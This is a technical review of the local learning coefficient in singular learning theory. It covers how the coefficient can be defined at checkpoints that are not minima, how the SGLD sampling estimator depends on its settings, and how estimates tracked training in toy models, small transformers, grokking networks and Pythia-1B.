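Lau and colleagues keep the loss and the data, but replace the ball in the definition of the local free energy with a Gaussian prior centred on v, which holds the parameters near v. Its density is proportional to exp(−(γ/2)‖w − v‖²). The learning coefficient at v could then be defined as the coefficient of log n in the resulting free energy. Even at a local minimum, Lau and colleagues only conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC for suitable values of γ, and they leave the conditions on γ to later work.

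If v is not a stationary point of the loss, adding the penalty does not make it one, because the penalty's gradient at v is zero. For example, with a loss of w²/2 and a checkpoint at v = 0.35, the posterior for n samples is centred at 0.35γ/(n + γ), ignoring sampling noise. For γ = 100, the centre is at 0.175 when n = 100 and 0.0035 when n = 10,000.

The coefficient in the limit depends on how γ changes with n.

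- If γ stays fixed, the data eventually overwhelm the prior wherever the prior is positive. The posterior leaves v for the global optimum, and the coefficient becomes the global λ, which is the same for every checkpoint.
- If γ grows in proportion to n, the penalty becomes a permanent part of the loss. Once it is strong enough to outweigh any downward curvature, the combined loss has a single minimum with positive curvature in every direction. The coefficient is then d/2, the parameter count again.

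Neither limit distinguishes one checkpoint from another. The penalized posterior can therefore provide information about a particular checkpoint only at finite n and γ, and the result depends on both.

Subtracting g·(w − v) from the loss cancels the gradient at v, but v can still be a saddle. The answer would also depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas coordinate independence is one of the LLC's main advantages. This happens because a smooth change of coordinates can change the rank of the Hessian at a point where the original loss is not stationary.

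### The minimum that training would reach next

The remaining option is to follow the gradient of the population loss downhill from v, in infinitesimally small steps, until the gradient vanishes, and to measure the LLC there. If the loss is analytic and the path stays in a bounded region, a theorem of Stanisław Łojasiewicz guarantees that the path converges to a single point. That point is usually a local minimum, in which case the ordinary definition applies.

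This works well when v is close to a minimum. Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on deep linear networks, for which the true coefficients are known. It was accurate both at exact global minima and at parameters that stochastic gradient descent found, which may not have been minima.

Further from a minimum, the definition stops describing the checkpoint. All points along a downhill path, including the random initialization, lead to the same endpoint and so have the same coefficient. A definition intended to track how complexity develops during training would then show no development. Real training does not follow the path exactly, so the value could change between checkpoints. But the changes would reflect noise and step sizes that had diverted the run towards a different minimum, rather than what the network had learned so far.

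Language models also present practical obstacles. Finding the endpoint means completing training that the developers chose not to complete, and the answer may depend on the learning-rate schedule and weight decay.

### What the coefficient can still be used for

When the point is a minimum, λ can be interpreted in terms of code length, posterior mass or generalization. The repaired definitions differ in which of these interpretations they keep.

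The code-length interpretation carries over best to a point that is not a minimum. With behavioural divergence, the code length is the number of bits needed to state the weights precisely enough to reproduce the checkpoint's predictions to within ε, and this makes sense at any v. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, extend the code to the training data. The total code length is the information needed to pick out the neighbourhood of v from the initialization distribution, plus the average number of bits needed to encode the data with networks from that neighbourhood. They see it as an advantage that they can study networks far from a minimum without a localizing term.

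Defining the neighbourhood by behavioural divergence loosens the connection to the training loss. In the w²/2 example with v = 0.35, parameters within a behavioural divergence of 0.0001 can have losses that differ from the checkpoint's by 0.005, fifty times as much. The increases and decreases almost cancel when averaged over the neighbourhood in this example, so they hardly affect the total code length. An individual network from the neighbourhood can still be noticeably better or worse than v.

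The learning coefficient's interpretation in terms of posterior mass is harder to preserve at a point that is not a minimum. λ_B log n is the complexity term in a posterior for data that the checkpoint itself generated. On real data, the posterior mass of a small ball around v is well defined, but as n grows it concentrates at the downhill edge of the ball, where the exponent is the uninformative (d + 1)/2.

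Simplified data preserve the posterior interpretation until the number of samples becomes too large. In the two-parameter example, ignoring a pattern of strength s increases the loss by s²/2 nats per sample. For s = 0.01, the total increase is a negligible half a nat after 10,000 samples. After a million samples it is 50 nats, and the posterior has left the region around the origin.

The penalized definition keeps an exact Bayesian meaning at finite γ, since its free energy is the negative log marginal likelihood under a prior centred on v. This prior is odd, though, because it depends on v, which training found using the data. The free energy is a usable code length only if the receiver already has the checkpoint.

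The coefficient's link to generalization weakens the most. λ_B/n is the expected excess loss of a Bayesian learner with the same architecture that learns to imitate the checkpoint from n of its outputs. It measures how hard the network is to copy, and by itself it doesn't measure how well the network predicts. If we keep the inputs but replace all the correct answers, the checkpoint's real loss may change enormously while λ_B stays unchanged.

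The penalized version has a different link to generalization. Lau and colleagues, and later *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), note that Lau and colleagues' estimate resembles the "expected sharpness" in PAC-Bayes bounds, which is the average rise in loss when noise perturbs the weights. PAC-Bayes bounds do not require a minimum, which makes them promising for checkpoints, but the usual bounds require a prior fixed before seeing the data. This rules out a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. With a permissible prior, the bound also includes a term that grows with the distance the weights have moved during training, and the localized coefficient omits that term.

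Measuring the learning coefficient at the next minimum preserves all three interpretations, subject to the usual conditions on the variance. However, the interpretations then apply to the network that further training would produce, whose predictions may differ considerably from the checkpoint's.

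## What the sampling estimator reports away from a minimum

In practice, researchers use a sampling estimator that Lau and colleagues designed for local minima, rather than computing any of these definitions. The estimator returns a number at any checkpoint, even where no learning coefficient exists. Away from a minimum, that number depends heavily on the sampler's settings, and a loss with one parameter is enough to show how.

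### The estimator and its settings

Let w* be the checkpoint (v in the previous section). The estimate is

λ̂(w*) = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)).

The expectation is over a tempered posterior with the localizing penalty from the previous section. Its density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The estimator averages the rise in loss from the checkpoint to nearby sampled parameters and multiplies it by nβ. As in WBIC, the average of nL_n(w) rises by about λ log n at β = 1/log n, so multiplying by β leaves λ. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (Takio and Suzuki, 2025) gives the expansion for β = β₀/log n with any constant β₀. The random error in estimates based on this expansion shrinks only as 1/√(log n), a factor that is still 0.27 when n is one million.

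SGLD supplies the samples. The chain starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly adds the step

Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + η,

where L_m is the loss on a random batch of m samples and η is fresh normal noise with variance ε in each coordinate. Without the noise, this would be gradient descent on the loss plus a penalty for leaving w*. With the noise, a long chain of small steps should visit parameters roughly in proportion to the density above. The user has to choose five settings.

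- The weight on the loss, nβ, which acts as an effective number of samples. Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log n. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, use nβ = m/log m instead, because a large nβ requires tiny steps and very long chains. With batches of 100 this gives 21.7, however large the dataset is.
- The localization strength, γ, which sets how hard the penalty pulls the chain back to the checkpoint.
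- The step size, ε. Lau and colleagues consider this the most important setting for accuracy.
- The batch size, m. Hoogland and colleagues found that it made little difference within the range they tried, as long as nβ stayed fixed.
- The number of steps, T. Users often discard the early steps, before the loss has levelled off. Lau and colleagues kept only the last 10%.

### How the sampling fails

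Hoogland and colleagues illustrate three ways the estimator can fail. If the gradient steps are too large, the chain becomes unstable and the estimate explodes. If ε is too small, the chain ends before the estimate has converged. If γ is too small, the chain moves to parameters with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can make the estimate negative, even though a true learning coefficient is always positive.

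Lau and colleagues warn that negative estimates can occur even at a local minimum, if the chain leaves the minimum's basin. Smaller steps or shorter chains make this less likely but explore less of the neighbourhood. A larger γ also helps, but it can outweigh the loss that the sampler is supposed to measure, so they recommend values between 1 and 10. In their experiments on the image classifier ResNet18, they removed the rare negative and divergent estimates by hand.

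They suggest two checks. First, the loss along the chain should become flat, because even a slow upward slope can mean a serious underestimate of the learning coefficient. Second, they compute the acceptance probability used in a related algorithm that rejects inaccurate steps, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the steps should be smaller, although their printed advice wrongly reverses this.

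There is little theory to support the estimator here. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence guarantees for SGLD hold only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient violates this condition whenever N is greater than one. An earlier theorem shows that when the gradient grows faster than linearly, even the full-batch version of the algorithm diverges. Short chains that stay near their starting point often work anyway, but nobody has yet proved why.

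With strong enough localization, Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates throughout training, even far from any minimum. They found this surprising because one would expect the chains there to move toward lower loss.

### One direction, worked exactly

Measure w from the checkpoint and suppose that the loss changes by gw + hw²/2, where g is the gradient and h the curvature. The localized posterior is then exactly normal. Writing P = nβh + γ, its mean is −nβg/P and its variance is 1/P. Averaging the loss over this distribution gives

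λ̂ = ½ · nβh/P − ((nβg)²/P)(1 − nβh/(2P)).

The first term measures how tightly the loss constrains this direction. It is close to 1/2, the correct coefficient for a quadratic direction, when nβh is much larger than γ, and close to zero when γ is much larger than nβh. The second term comes from the gradient and always lowers the estimate, because the posterior shifts toward lower loss.

In the earlier example of early stopping, the loss is w²/2 and the checkpoint is at 0.35, so g = 0.35 and h = 1. The coefficient at the minimum is 1/2. With 10,000 samples, β = 1/log n and γ = 1, the estimate is −66. The chain moves to the minimum, and nearly all of the −66 comes from the checkpoint's excess loss of 0.06 multiplied by nβ. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, the estimate is −0.02, because strong localization removes almost all of the 1/2 along with the large negative term.

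With many parameters, the same formula applies along each eigenvector of the Hessian, and the contributions add up. Let h₀ = γ/(nβ). Apart from the gradient terms, the estimate is

½ Σ h_i/(h_i + h₀).

This is a soft count of constrained directions. A direction with curvature far above h₀ adds 1/2, one with curvature h₀ adds 1/4, and one with curvature far below h₀ adds almost nothing. Directions that curve downwards subtract from the total. If the curvature is below −h₀, the pull is too weak to keep the chain from drifting away.

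Other estimators respond to a gradient differently. Takio and Suzuki describe one due to Imai, which uses β² times the variance of nL_n(w) over the posterior and does not need the loss at the checkpoint. In the quadratic example it gives

½(nβh/P)² + (nβg)²γ²/P³,

so a gradient raises this estimate but lowers the usual one. A large disagreement between the two would be a warning that the checkpoint is not at a minimum. But Takio and Suzuki found Imai's estimates highly variable even in small models, and noise from using mini-batches would inflate the variance further.

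### The settings used for language models

Chen and Murfet report using nβ = 10, γ = 300, 100 steps and a step size of 0.0001 or 0.00001 for the open language model Pythia-6.9B. The cut-off curvature h₀ is therefore 30. A gradient of norm 1 along flat directions lowers the estimate by (10 × 1)²/300, or 1/3, while a single direction with curvature 150 adds 0.42, which more than offsets this. The gradient norm would have to reach 10 to lower the estimate by about 33.

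Localization therefore partly explains the stability that surprised Hoogland and colleagues. At settings like these, it keeps the chain from moving far downhill even if the checkpoint is far from a minimum, so a stable positive estimate is not evidence that the checkpoint is near one.

Although directions with curvature far below 30 hardly count individually, there may be billions of them. If all 6.9 billion had a curvature of one millionth, they would add about 115 in total. When every curvature is far below h₀, the whole estimate is approximately

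(nβ/γ)(½ tr H − nβ‖g‖²),

where tr H is the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues. Increasing γ further would then shrink the estimate without changing its sign, which is positive if the trace exceeds 2nβ‖g‖². In this regime the estimate, at a minimum, is just the average curvature in different units. It becomes the ordinary Gaussian measure of sharpness, from which Lau and colleagues wanted to distinguish the LLC.

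Whether real estimates fall in that regime depends on the network and the settings. In a small regression transformer that Hoogland and colleagues studied, h₀ was 1. The estimate sometimes rose while the trace and the largest eigenvalue fell, so it measured more than total curvature.

Chain length imposes a second cut-off. After T steps from the checkpoint, the chain's variance in a given direction has reached a fraction 1 − exp(−εPT) of its final value. For weakly curved directions in the Pythia setup, this fraction is 95% at the larger step size but only 26% at the smaller. Even without any pull, a direction counts fully only if its curvature is well above 1/(εnβT). The table compares the two cut-offs, and the larger has more effect.

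| Network | nβ | γ | Cut-off from the pull, γ/(nβ) | Cut-off from chain length, 1/(εnβT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear, about 100 million parameters (Lau and colleagues) | 72,000 | 1 | 0.000014 | 0.014 |
| ResNet18 (Lau and colleagues) | 4,600 | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.4 |
| Two-layer transformer (Hoogland and colleagues) | 22 | 100 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-6.9B (Chen and Murfet) | 10 | 300 | 30 | 10 or 100 |

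Curvature depends on the scale of a network's weights, so the rows are better for comparing settings than networks. For the two-layer transformer, the paper's text gives γ as 100 but its settings table gives 200, which would double the first cut-off. Even so, the language-model estimates clearly use a much coarser resolution than the estimates for the deep linear networks on which Lau and colleagues validated the method. Their rule β = 1/log n would give an nβ of 10 for a dataset of about 36 samples.

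### Chen and Murfet's coarser distribution

To explain the stability, Chen and Murfet ask how much the estimate would change if the sampler used their simplified data, which omits the weaker modes, instead of the real data.

Their theorem requires the model to be insensitive to the discarded modes. Throughout the region that the chains visit, switching to the simplified data must change the gradient of the population loss by less than A and the loss itself by less than B. They expect the gradient changes to be small because a network has limited capacity to memorize rare phrases and may be unable to learn fine distinctions before coarse ones.

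If the step size is constant, and leaving out small allowances for sampling error, the two estimates then differ by less than

nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

with high probability. Here Q limits how fast the loss changes as the weights move, and M limits how fast its gradient changes. The theorem also requires that

- the chains stay in a bounded region, where the model gives every possible continuation at least some fixed positive probability
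- the dataset and the batches are large enough
- nβM lies between γ − 2/ε and γ.

Chen and Murfet call the need for large batches a weakness of their treatment, since the point of SGLD is that small batches suffice.

The proof compares two chains that start from the same checkpoint and use the same random noise, one on each dataset. At every step, the difference in data can push the chains apart by at most about εnβA/2. Curvature can widen the existing gap by up to a fraction εnβM/2 of its size, while the pull towards the checkpoint narrows it by a fraction εγ/2. If γ is greater than nβM, the narrowing exceeds the widening and the gap stays bounded.

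With the Pythia settings, this condition becomes M < 30. Chen and Murfet doubt that it holds. They found no measurements of the largest Hessian eigenvalue for large transformers, but it was about 150 for a trained ResNet with 270,000 parameters. Halving nβ and doubling γ would raise the limit to 120, which is at least the right order of magnitude. They say the condition would be unrealistic if M were orders of magnitude larger. They are more comfortable with Q < 10, because gradient norms stayed below 10, apart from rare spikes, during training of 7- and 70-billion-parameter models.

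The condition on M may be stricter than necessary, because the proof uses only the size of the curvature, not its sign. Upward curvature brings the chains together if the steps are small enough, but the proof treats it as if it could drive them apart. Requiring the curvature to be at least −30 in every direction should be enough, and the ResNet eigenvalue of 150 does not violate this weaker condition.

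Even if M is below 30, the discarded modes must have very little effect. If M is 15 and Q is 10, the bound is about 6.7A + 20B. The difference would then stay below 1 if, for example, the gradient changed by less than 0.075 and the loss by less than 0.025 nats.

The theorem also depends on the localization. M < 30 means every curvature is below the cut-off h₀, so no single direction can add more than 1/4 to the estimate. The sampler gives indistinguishable results for the two datasets partly because the localization keeps both chains close to the same point.

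Similar estimates on the two datasets also don't show that the checkpoint is a minimum for either. In the earlier model with mean ab and a half-learned pattern, now of strength s = 0.01, removing the pattern from the data changes the gradient at the checkpoint by only s^(3/2), or 0.001. The estimator would therefore give nearly the same result on both datasets.

Chen and Murfet's account is more convincing as a description of resolution. Since β multiplies the whole bound, sampling at a higher β requires smaller A and B to keep the estimates equally close, so the simplified dataset must retain finer modes. The soft count also resolves finer detail at higher β. The population loss is an average over the data, so a direction that matters only for one rare phrase has a curvature proportional to the phrase's frequency. Raising nβ lowers h₀, so directions for rarer phrases begin to contribute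 to the soft count.

### Tests against known coefficients

Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, first checked whether SGLD's mini-batches distort the result, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and between 100 and 100,000 samples. SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the full dataset at every step. This supports using SGLD, but it can't show that either method finds the true λ, which nobody had calculated for any deep nonlinear network.

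Deep linear networks have known learning coefficients. The accurate results of Lau and colleagues, mentioned earlier, came from hundreds of random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million parameters, each tested on data generated from its own outputs, although some chains diverged and produced no estimate. The comparison was flawed because the formula they used gives the lowest coefficient among all the global optima. As Hitchcock and Hoogland point out, this is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the optimum where the chain started.

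Hitchcock and Hoogland constructed optima whose local coefficients they could calculate exactly. Some were the most degenerate optima, with the lowest coefficient, in networks of up to about 100 million parameters. Others were more typical optima, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation takes too much computation beyond that size. They compared five samplers over a range of step sizes.

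Every sampler seemed able to reach an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, a significant fraction of chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, which adapt the step to each parameter's recent gradients, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. They were also better at ranking networks by their true coefficients, which matters more than absolute accuracy when researchers track changes over training. All the samplers behaved differently at typical optima than at the most degenerate ones. SGLD was accurate at typical optima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones.

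Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried the samplers on individual attention heads of a four-layer language model, where the true values are unknown. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version failed visibly and returned no number, while SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate without warning.

All the tests with known coefficients used realizable models, either at a global optimum or where gradient descent had converged near such an optimum, so they support the estimator in the setting Lau and colleagues designed it for. They don't cover misspecified networks or checkpoints with a substantial gradient, where there is no agreed true value to compare the estimate with.

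### Whether the exact coefficient is the right target

A more basic objection is that λ itself is the wrong thing to estimate. The post *learning zero and what slt gets wrong about it* says that papers on singular learning theory repeatedly make the mistake of claiming that machine learning models are singular in the limit of infinite data and that λ controls their generalization and free energy. It adds that this mistake does not affect the empirical results.

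The earlier loss w₁² + 0.000001·w₂² shows why the estimate can differ from the exact coefficient. It has curvatures of 2 and 0.000002 and an exact coefficient of 1. At the minimum, the soft count is 0.03 for h₀ = 30, 0.50 for h₀ = 0.001 and 1.00 for h₀ = 10⁻⁹. The middle value is the most useful at realistic sample sizes, because it counts only the direction that the data constrain. A real network probably has slight curvature in almost every direction that is not an exact symmetry, so its exact coefficient would hardly distinguish it from another trained network.

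The estimate also has an exact meaning at finite nβ, without any limit. Let F(β) be the free energy of the localized posterior. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of nL_n(w), so

λ̂ = β · d/dβ [F(β) − nβL_n(w*)].

The estimate is therefore the rate at which the complexity part of the local free energy grows as log β increases. In the asymptotic theory, this rate converges to λ. In a network with curvatures of many sizes, it may keep changing across all practical values of β, and how it changes is informative. The identity holds at any checkpoint, even one where the gradient is nonzero, although the rate can be negative there.

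In *Learning Capacity*, Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023) study a closely related finite-sample quantity, treating the number of samples as the inverse temperature. For many deep networks on typical datasets, this quantity is a tiny fraction of the parameter count and correlates well with test loss. It also changes with the number of samples, as we would expect if the amount of data determines which parameter directions contribute to it.

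If the useful information is in how the estimate varies with temperature, measuring at a single temperature discards most of it. *Memorization-generalization in practice* argues that singular learning theory has traditionally looked only at the scale just above the one where a network memorizes individual examples. On this view, the measurement mainly reflects the least efficient mechanism in the network that is still more efficient than memorization. In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob calls the experimental use of tempering one of the theory's most valuable contributions so far. Chen and Murfet cite him on this point and note that studies of transformers have rarely varied β except to tune the sampler.

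Unlike the LLC, the estimate at a finite temperature depends on the choice of coordinates. Furman and Lau found that rescaling the weights of ReLU networks left the estimate unchanged, but only if the sampler's steps were rescaled to match. The standard pull treats all weights alike. If the weights just before a normalization layer double in size during training, the network's predictions stay the same, but the curvature in those directions falls to a quarter of its previous value. At h₀ = 30, the contribution to the estimate from a direction with curvature 3 would then fall from 0.045 to 0.012.

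## What estimates taken during training have shown

An estimate that depends on the sampler's settings and the scale of the weights could still be useful if it changed together with something researchers can measure separately. Several studies have looked for such a relationship during training, in networks with 18 to a billion parameters.

### A toy network with exact coefficients

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network small enough for exact calculation. The network compresses six inputs into two hidden dimensions and reconstructs them, with only one input nonzero at a time. Each input has a two-dimensional weight vector and a bias, for a total of 18 parameters. At the most important critical points of the population loss (points where the gradient is zero), the weight vectors form regular polygons.

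At the 6-gon, only a rotation of the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so 17 directions are constrained and λ is 8.5. At the 5-gon, one input is unused, and its two weights and bias can also vary without affecting the loss. That leaves 14 constrained directions, so λ is 7. In a variant called the 5⁺-gon, the unused input has a positive bias, so again only the rotation leaves the loss unchanged.

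| Critical point | Population loss | Exact λ | Estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

The estimates are 6% to 17% too high. The estimate for the 5⁺-gon is above 9, although the true coefficient cannot exceed half the parameter count, which is 9. Chen and colleagues chose the sampler's step size by hand for each group of critical points. They also discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss, which would tend to push the averages up.

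They then trained the network by stochastic gradient descent on 1,000 samples and estimated the LLC along the way. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values of the known critical points, and each drop came with a jump in the estimate. This is good evidence that the estimates follow real structure, because the polygons are visible in the weights without any sampling. The conditions were favorable, though, because the gradient is close to zero on a plateau, and some runs started near a high-loss critical point to make them pass through several plateaus.

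The sampler ran with the same settings at every checkpoint because tuning it separately for each was impractical. With these settings, the estimates at the most degenerate critical points were negative, because the chains escaped to regions of lower loss. The estimates still ranked the critical points in the right order.

Samples from the Bayesian posterior moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between 600 and 700 data points, close to the 600 that the free energy formula predicts. But Chen and colleagues never saw gradient descent make that transition, although its training sets were large enough for the posterior to prefer the 6-gon. They conjecture that every transition in training has a Bayesian counterpart. Their analysis supports this for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two. But not every Bayesian transition has a counterpart in training, so the free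 energy formula could not predict where training would end.

### Stages in small transformers

Nobody knows the exact coefficients for transformers, so Hoogland and colleagues compared LLC estimates with changes in what the networks could do. They trained a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that solves linear regression problems from examples in its input. They smoothed the curve of estimates over training and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They acknowledge that the checkpoints are typically not local minima.

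| Network | Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| | 900–6,500 | Starts using position and learns common short phrases |
| | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token; the estimate falls |
| | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and predict what followed it |
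| | after 17,000 | No significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples |
| | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; the estimate falls |
| | after 320,000 | No significant change found |

The stages were reproducible. Over five random seeds, the first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared every time.

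The match between stages and abilities is weaker evidence. Hoogland and colleagues found the stage boundaries first, then looked for changes using measures specific to each network. They did not test how often arbitrary boundaries would line up with some change. The boundaries also depend on the smoothing, the spacing of checkpoints and the threshold for treating the curve as flat.

The falling estimates are more persuasive. In the regression transformer, the estimate dropped while performance on typical inputs was still improving. Over the same period, many weights in the normalization layers went to zero. This made the output insensitive to many other parameters, which should lower a measure of constrained directions. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the loss of these weights explains part of the drop, but they also say that existing theories of network development do not account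 for falling complexity.

For the regression transformer, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian revealed only one of the four stage boundaries, and they sometimes moved in the opposite direction to the LLC estimate. Both depend mostly on the sharpest directions. The soft count of constrained directions also comes from the Hessian alone, but it gives much more weight to moderately curved directions than they do. The mismatch therefore doesn't establish that the LLC estimate reflects anything beyond curvature.

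### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, then abruptly improves. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studies this in two-layer networks that add two numbers modulo a prime p. The training loss is near zero both before and after the improvement, so checkpoints from both periods should be much closer to minima than those of a language model. However, these are minima of the loss on a fixed training set, whereas λ in the earlier theorems is defined for the population loss.

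The networks have K hidden units that square their input, and for a generic solution Cullen and colleagues derive the exact coefficient

λ = ½ min(K(3p − 1), p²(2p + 1)).

Each unit has 2p input weights and p output weights. Doubling its input weights and quartering its output weights leaves the function unchanged, so each unit has 3p − 1 directions that change the function. The other term is an upper limit, reached when the units can already produce every function this type of network can compute.

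Below that ceiling, a generic solution is barely singular. With p = 97 and K hidden units, λ is 145K, while half the parameter count is 145.5K. Only special solutions can have a much lower coefficient, such as those in which many hidden units do the same thing. In that case, under some further conditions, Cullen and colleagues replace K with the number of distinct units. If a network with 1,000 hidden units used only 200 distinct ones, λ would be 29,000 instead of 145,000.

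They describe grokking as a move from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one with a lower coefficient. They find that LLC estimates from the training data track the onset of generalization and correlate with the severity of its delay under different training settings. They note that λ ranks the solutions by how much the posterior prefers them, while the optimizer determines when the network moves from one to the other.

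### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues ran the most demanding test, using 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B from initialization to the end of training. They chose to study bracket matching because they could identify this computation without any geometric measurement. Given a string of nested brackets of four types, the model has to predict the next closing bracket. The fully trained model's top prediction is correct at 59.5% of the scored positions, and most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually allowed there too. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time.

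Pythia-1B has 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs (the layers between the attention layers). Ji and colleagues disabled components and observed the predictions, which led them to assign 26 of these 144 components to a five-stage circuit. The circuit encodes each bracket, tracks the unmatched ones, determines which type must close next, converts that into a token and shapes the final prediction. To check this, they removed the directions that represent unmatched brackets from the components that write them. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at about 60%.

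To study the geometry, they perturbed one component at a time and measured behavioural divergence instead of the loss, so that every checkpoint was an exact minimum of the divergence. They also restricted the samples to a region where the divergence was at most 0.02 nats, so the predictions barely changed.

The Fisher information matrix is the Hessian of the behavioural divergence at the checkpoint. The LLC estimate is proportional to the trace of this matrix when the weight on the data is small, and becomes the soft count of constrained directions when the weight is large. Ji and colleagues computed the trace and the soft count for every component at every checkpoint.

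They then asked whether these quantities changed at the same time as the component's causal effect, meaning how much the predictions changed when they set its output to zero. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, the median rank correlation between changes in the Fisher trace and changes in the causal effect from one checkpoint to the next was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The adjusted correlation between the values themselves was only 0.15.

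The correlation of 0.51 mostly reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own effect with the median effect over all components, the correlation was still 0.50. When they used the effect of a randomly chosen other component instead, it was 0.26. The correlation was also similar for components in the circuit (0.56) and the rest (0.49). So the Fisher trace indicates when the model as a whole is changing, but is little help in identifying which component is responsible.

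| Measurement | Correlation with the component's own effect | With the model-wide median effect | With own effect, circuit components only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Soft count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Sensitivity to scaling the output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

All entries are medians for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, and the last two rows also adjust for the Fisher trace. The soft count, which is closest to what λ is meant to measure, is much more specific to the individual component. But it nearly fails on the 26 components whose role Ji and colleagues had established independently. Their explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by having a larger effect along directions that are already constrained, which does not change the number of them.

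The last row measures how fast the predictions change when the component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Setting the output to zero is an extreme case of the same scaling, so a high correlation is unsurprising. After Ji and colleagues adjusted for this sensitivity, the correlation for the Fisher trace fell from 0.51 to 0.07. Scaling a component's output is a better way to measure how much the component matters than estimating its LLC.

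A component's geometry can also change because weights elsewhere in the network change. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to find out which weights caused changes in the Fisher trace. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, later layers for 44% and earlier layers for 35%.

### What the estimate added to Fisher information

The quartic and higher terms, which affect λ but not the Hessian, were negligible in Pythia-1B wherever the predictions were preserved. These terms changed the estimate by a median of 0.03% at the highest resolution that Ji and colleagues checked by sampling. The average size of the quartic term also didn't help identify important components, since its adjusted correlation with causal effect was slightly negative.

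Higher-order terms were more informative about pairs of components. Ji and colleagues measured how much changing one component alters the network's response to changing another, beyond what the Fisher matrix captures. They compared this with the damage from removing both components, minus the sum of the damage from removing each one separately. The median correlation was about 0.15 over 43 pairs from the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs. The effect is weak, and the LLC estimate for a single component does not include it.

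Adding up estimates for single components can miss redundancy altogether. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly stand in for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with that sum of separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight.

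### How far the samples move

Ji and colleagues also ran the usual SGLD estimator on the ordinary loss, with the standard software library's settings. At each of four checkpoints, they sampled five components separately and then the full model. With a localization strength of γ = 100, the chains moved the weights by a median of three to seven times their typical size, depending on the step size. None ended in the region where predictions were preserved.

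The sampler's noise causes most of this movement. It spreads each unconstrained weight until the localizing pull balances the noise, at a standard deviation of 1/√γ. For γ = 100 that is 0.1, while a typical weight in Pythia-1B is about 0.02. Localization can therefore keep a chain from going far downhill while still letting the noise disturb every weight at once. Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B would give a standard deviation of about 0.03 to 0.06, which is also larger than a typical weight if the two models' weights are similar in size.

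A stronger pull does not solve the problem. Holding the weights within about 5% of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss has almost no influence, so the chain samples little besides the localizing prior.

With the standard settings, at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative at every combination of step size and data weight. The chains had in effect kept training the network on the bracket strings, which lowered the loss below its starting value.

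A larger sweep covered every component at every checkpoint, with a much smaller weight on the data, and failed differently. At the final checkpoint, sampling raised the full model's loss on closing brackets from 1.4 nats to 10.6, about as bad as guessing uniformly among all tokens. If sampling raises the loss to the same level at every checkpoint, the estimate is that level minus the checkpoint's own loss, multiplied by nβ. Across the 154 checkpoints, the full-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss. LLC estimates that rise during training may therefore add little information to the loss curve.

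This relationship was much weaker after the first 2,000 steps, and it cannot explain all the earlier results. It would make the estimate rise as the loss falls, but in the regression transformer the estimate fell while performance improved. In the grokking networks, the training loss was already near zero when the estimates changed.

### Relative and absolute values

The order of estimates is often more reliable than their size. In the large sweep, averaging over only the last 60 steps of each chain, rather than all of them, nearly doubled a typical estimate, but the two methods ranked the components almost identically (median correlation 0.994). Hoogland and colleagues likewise found that estimates from two versions of the loss ranked their checkpoints in the same order but differed in value for the last checkpoint.

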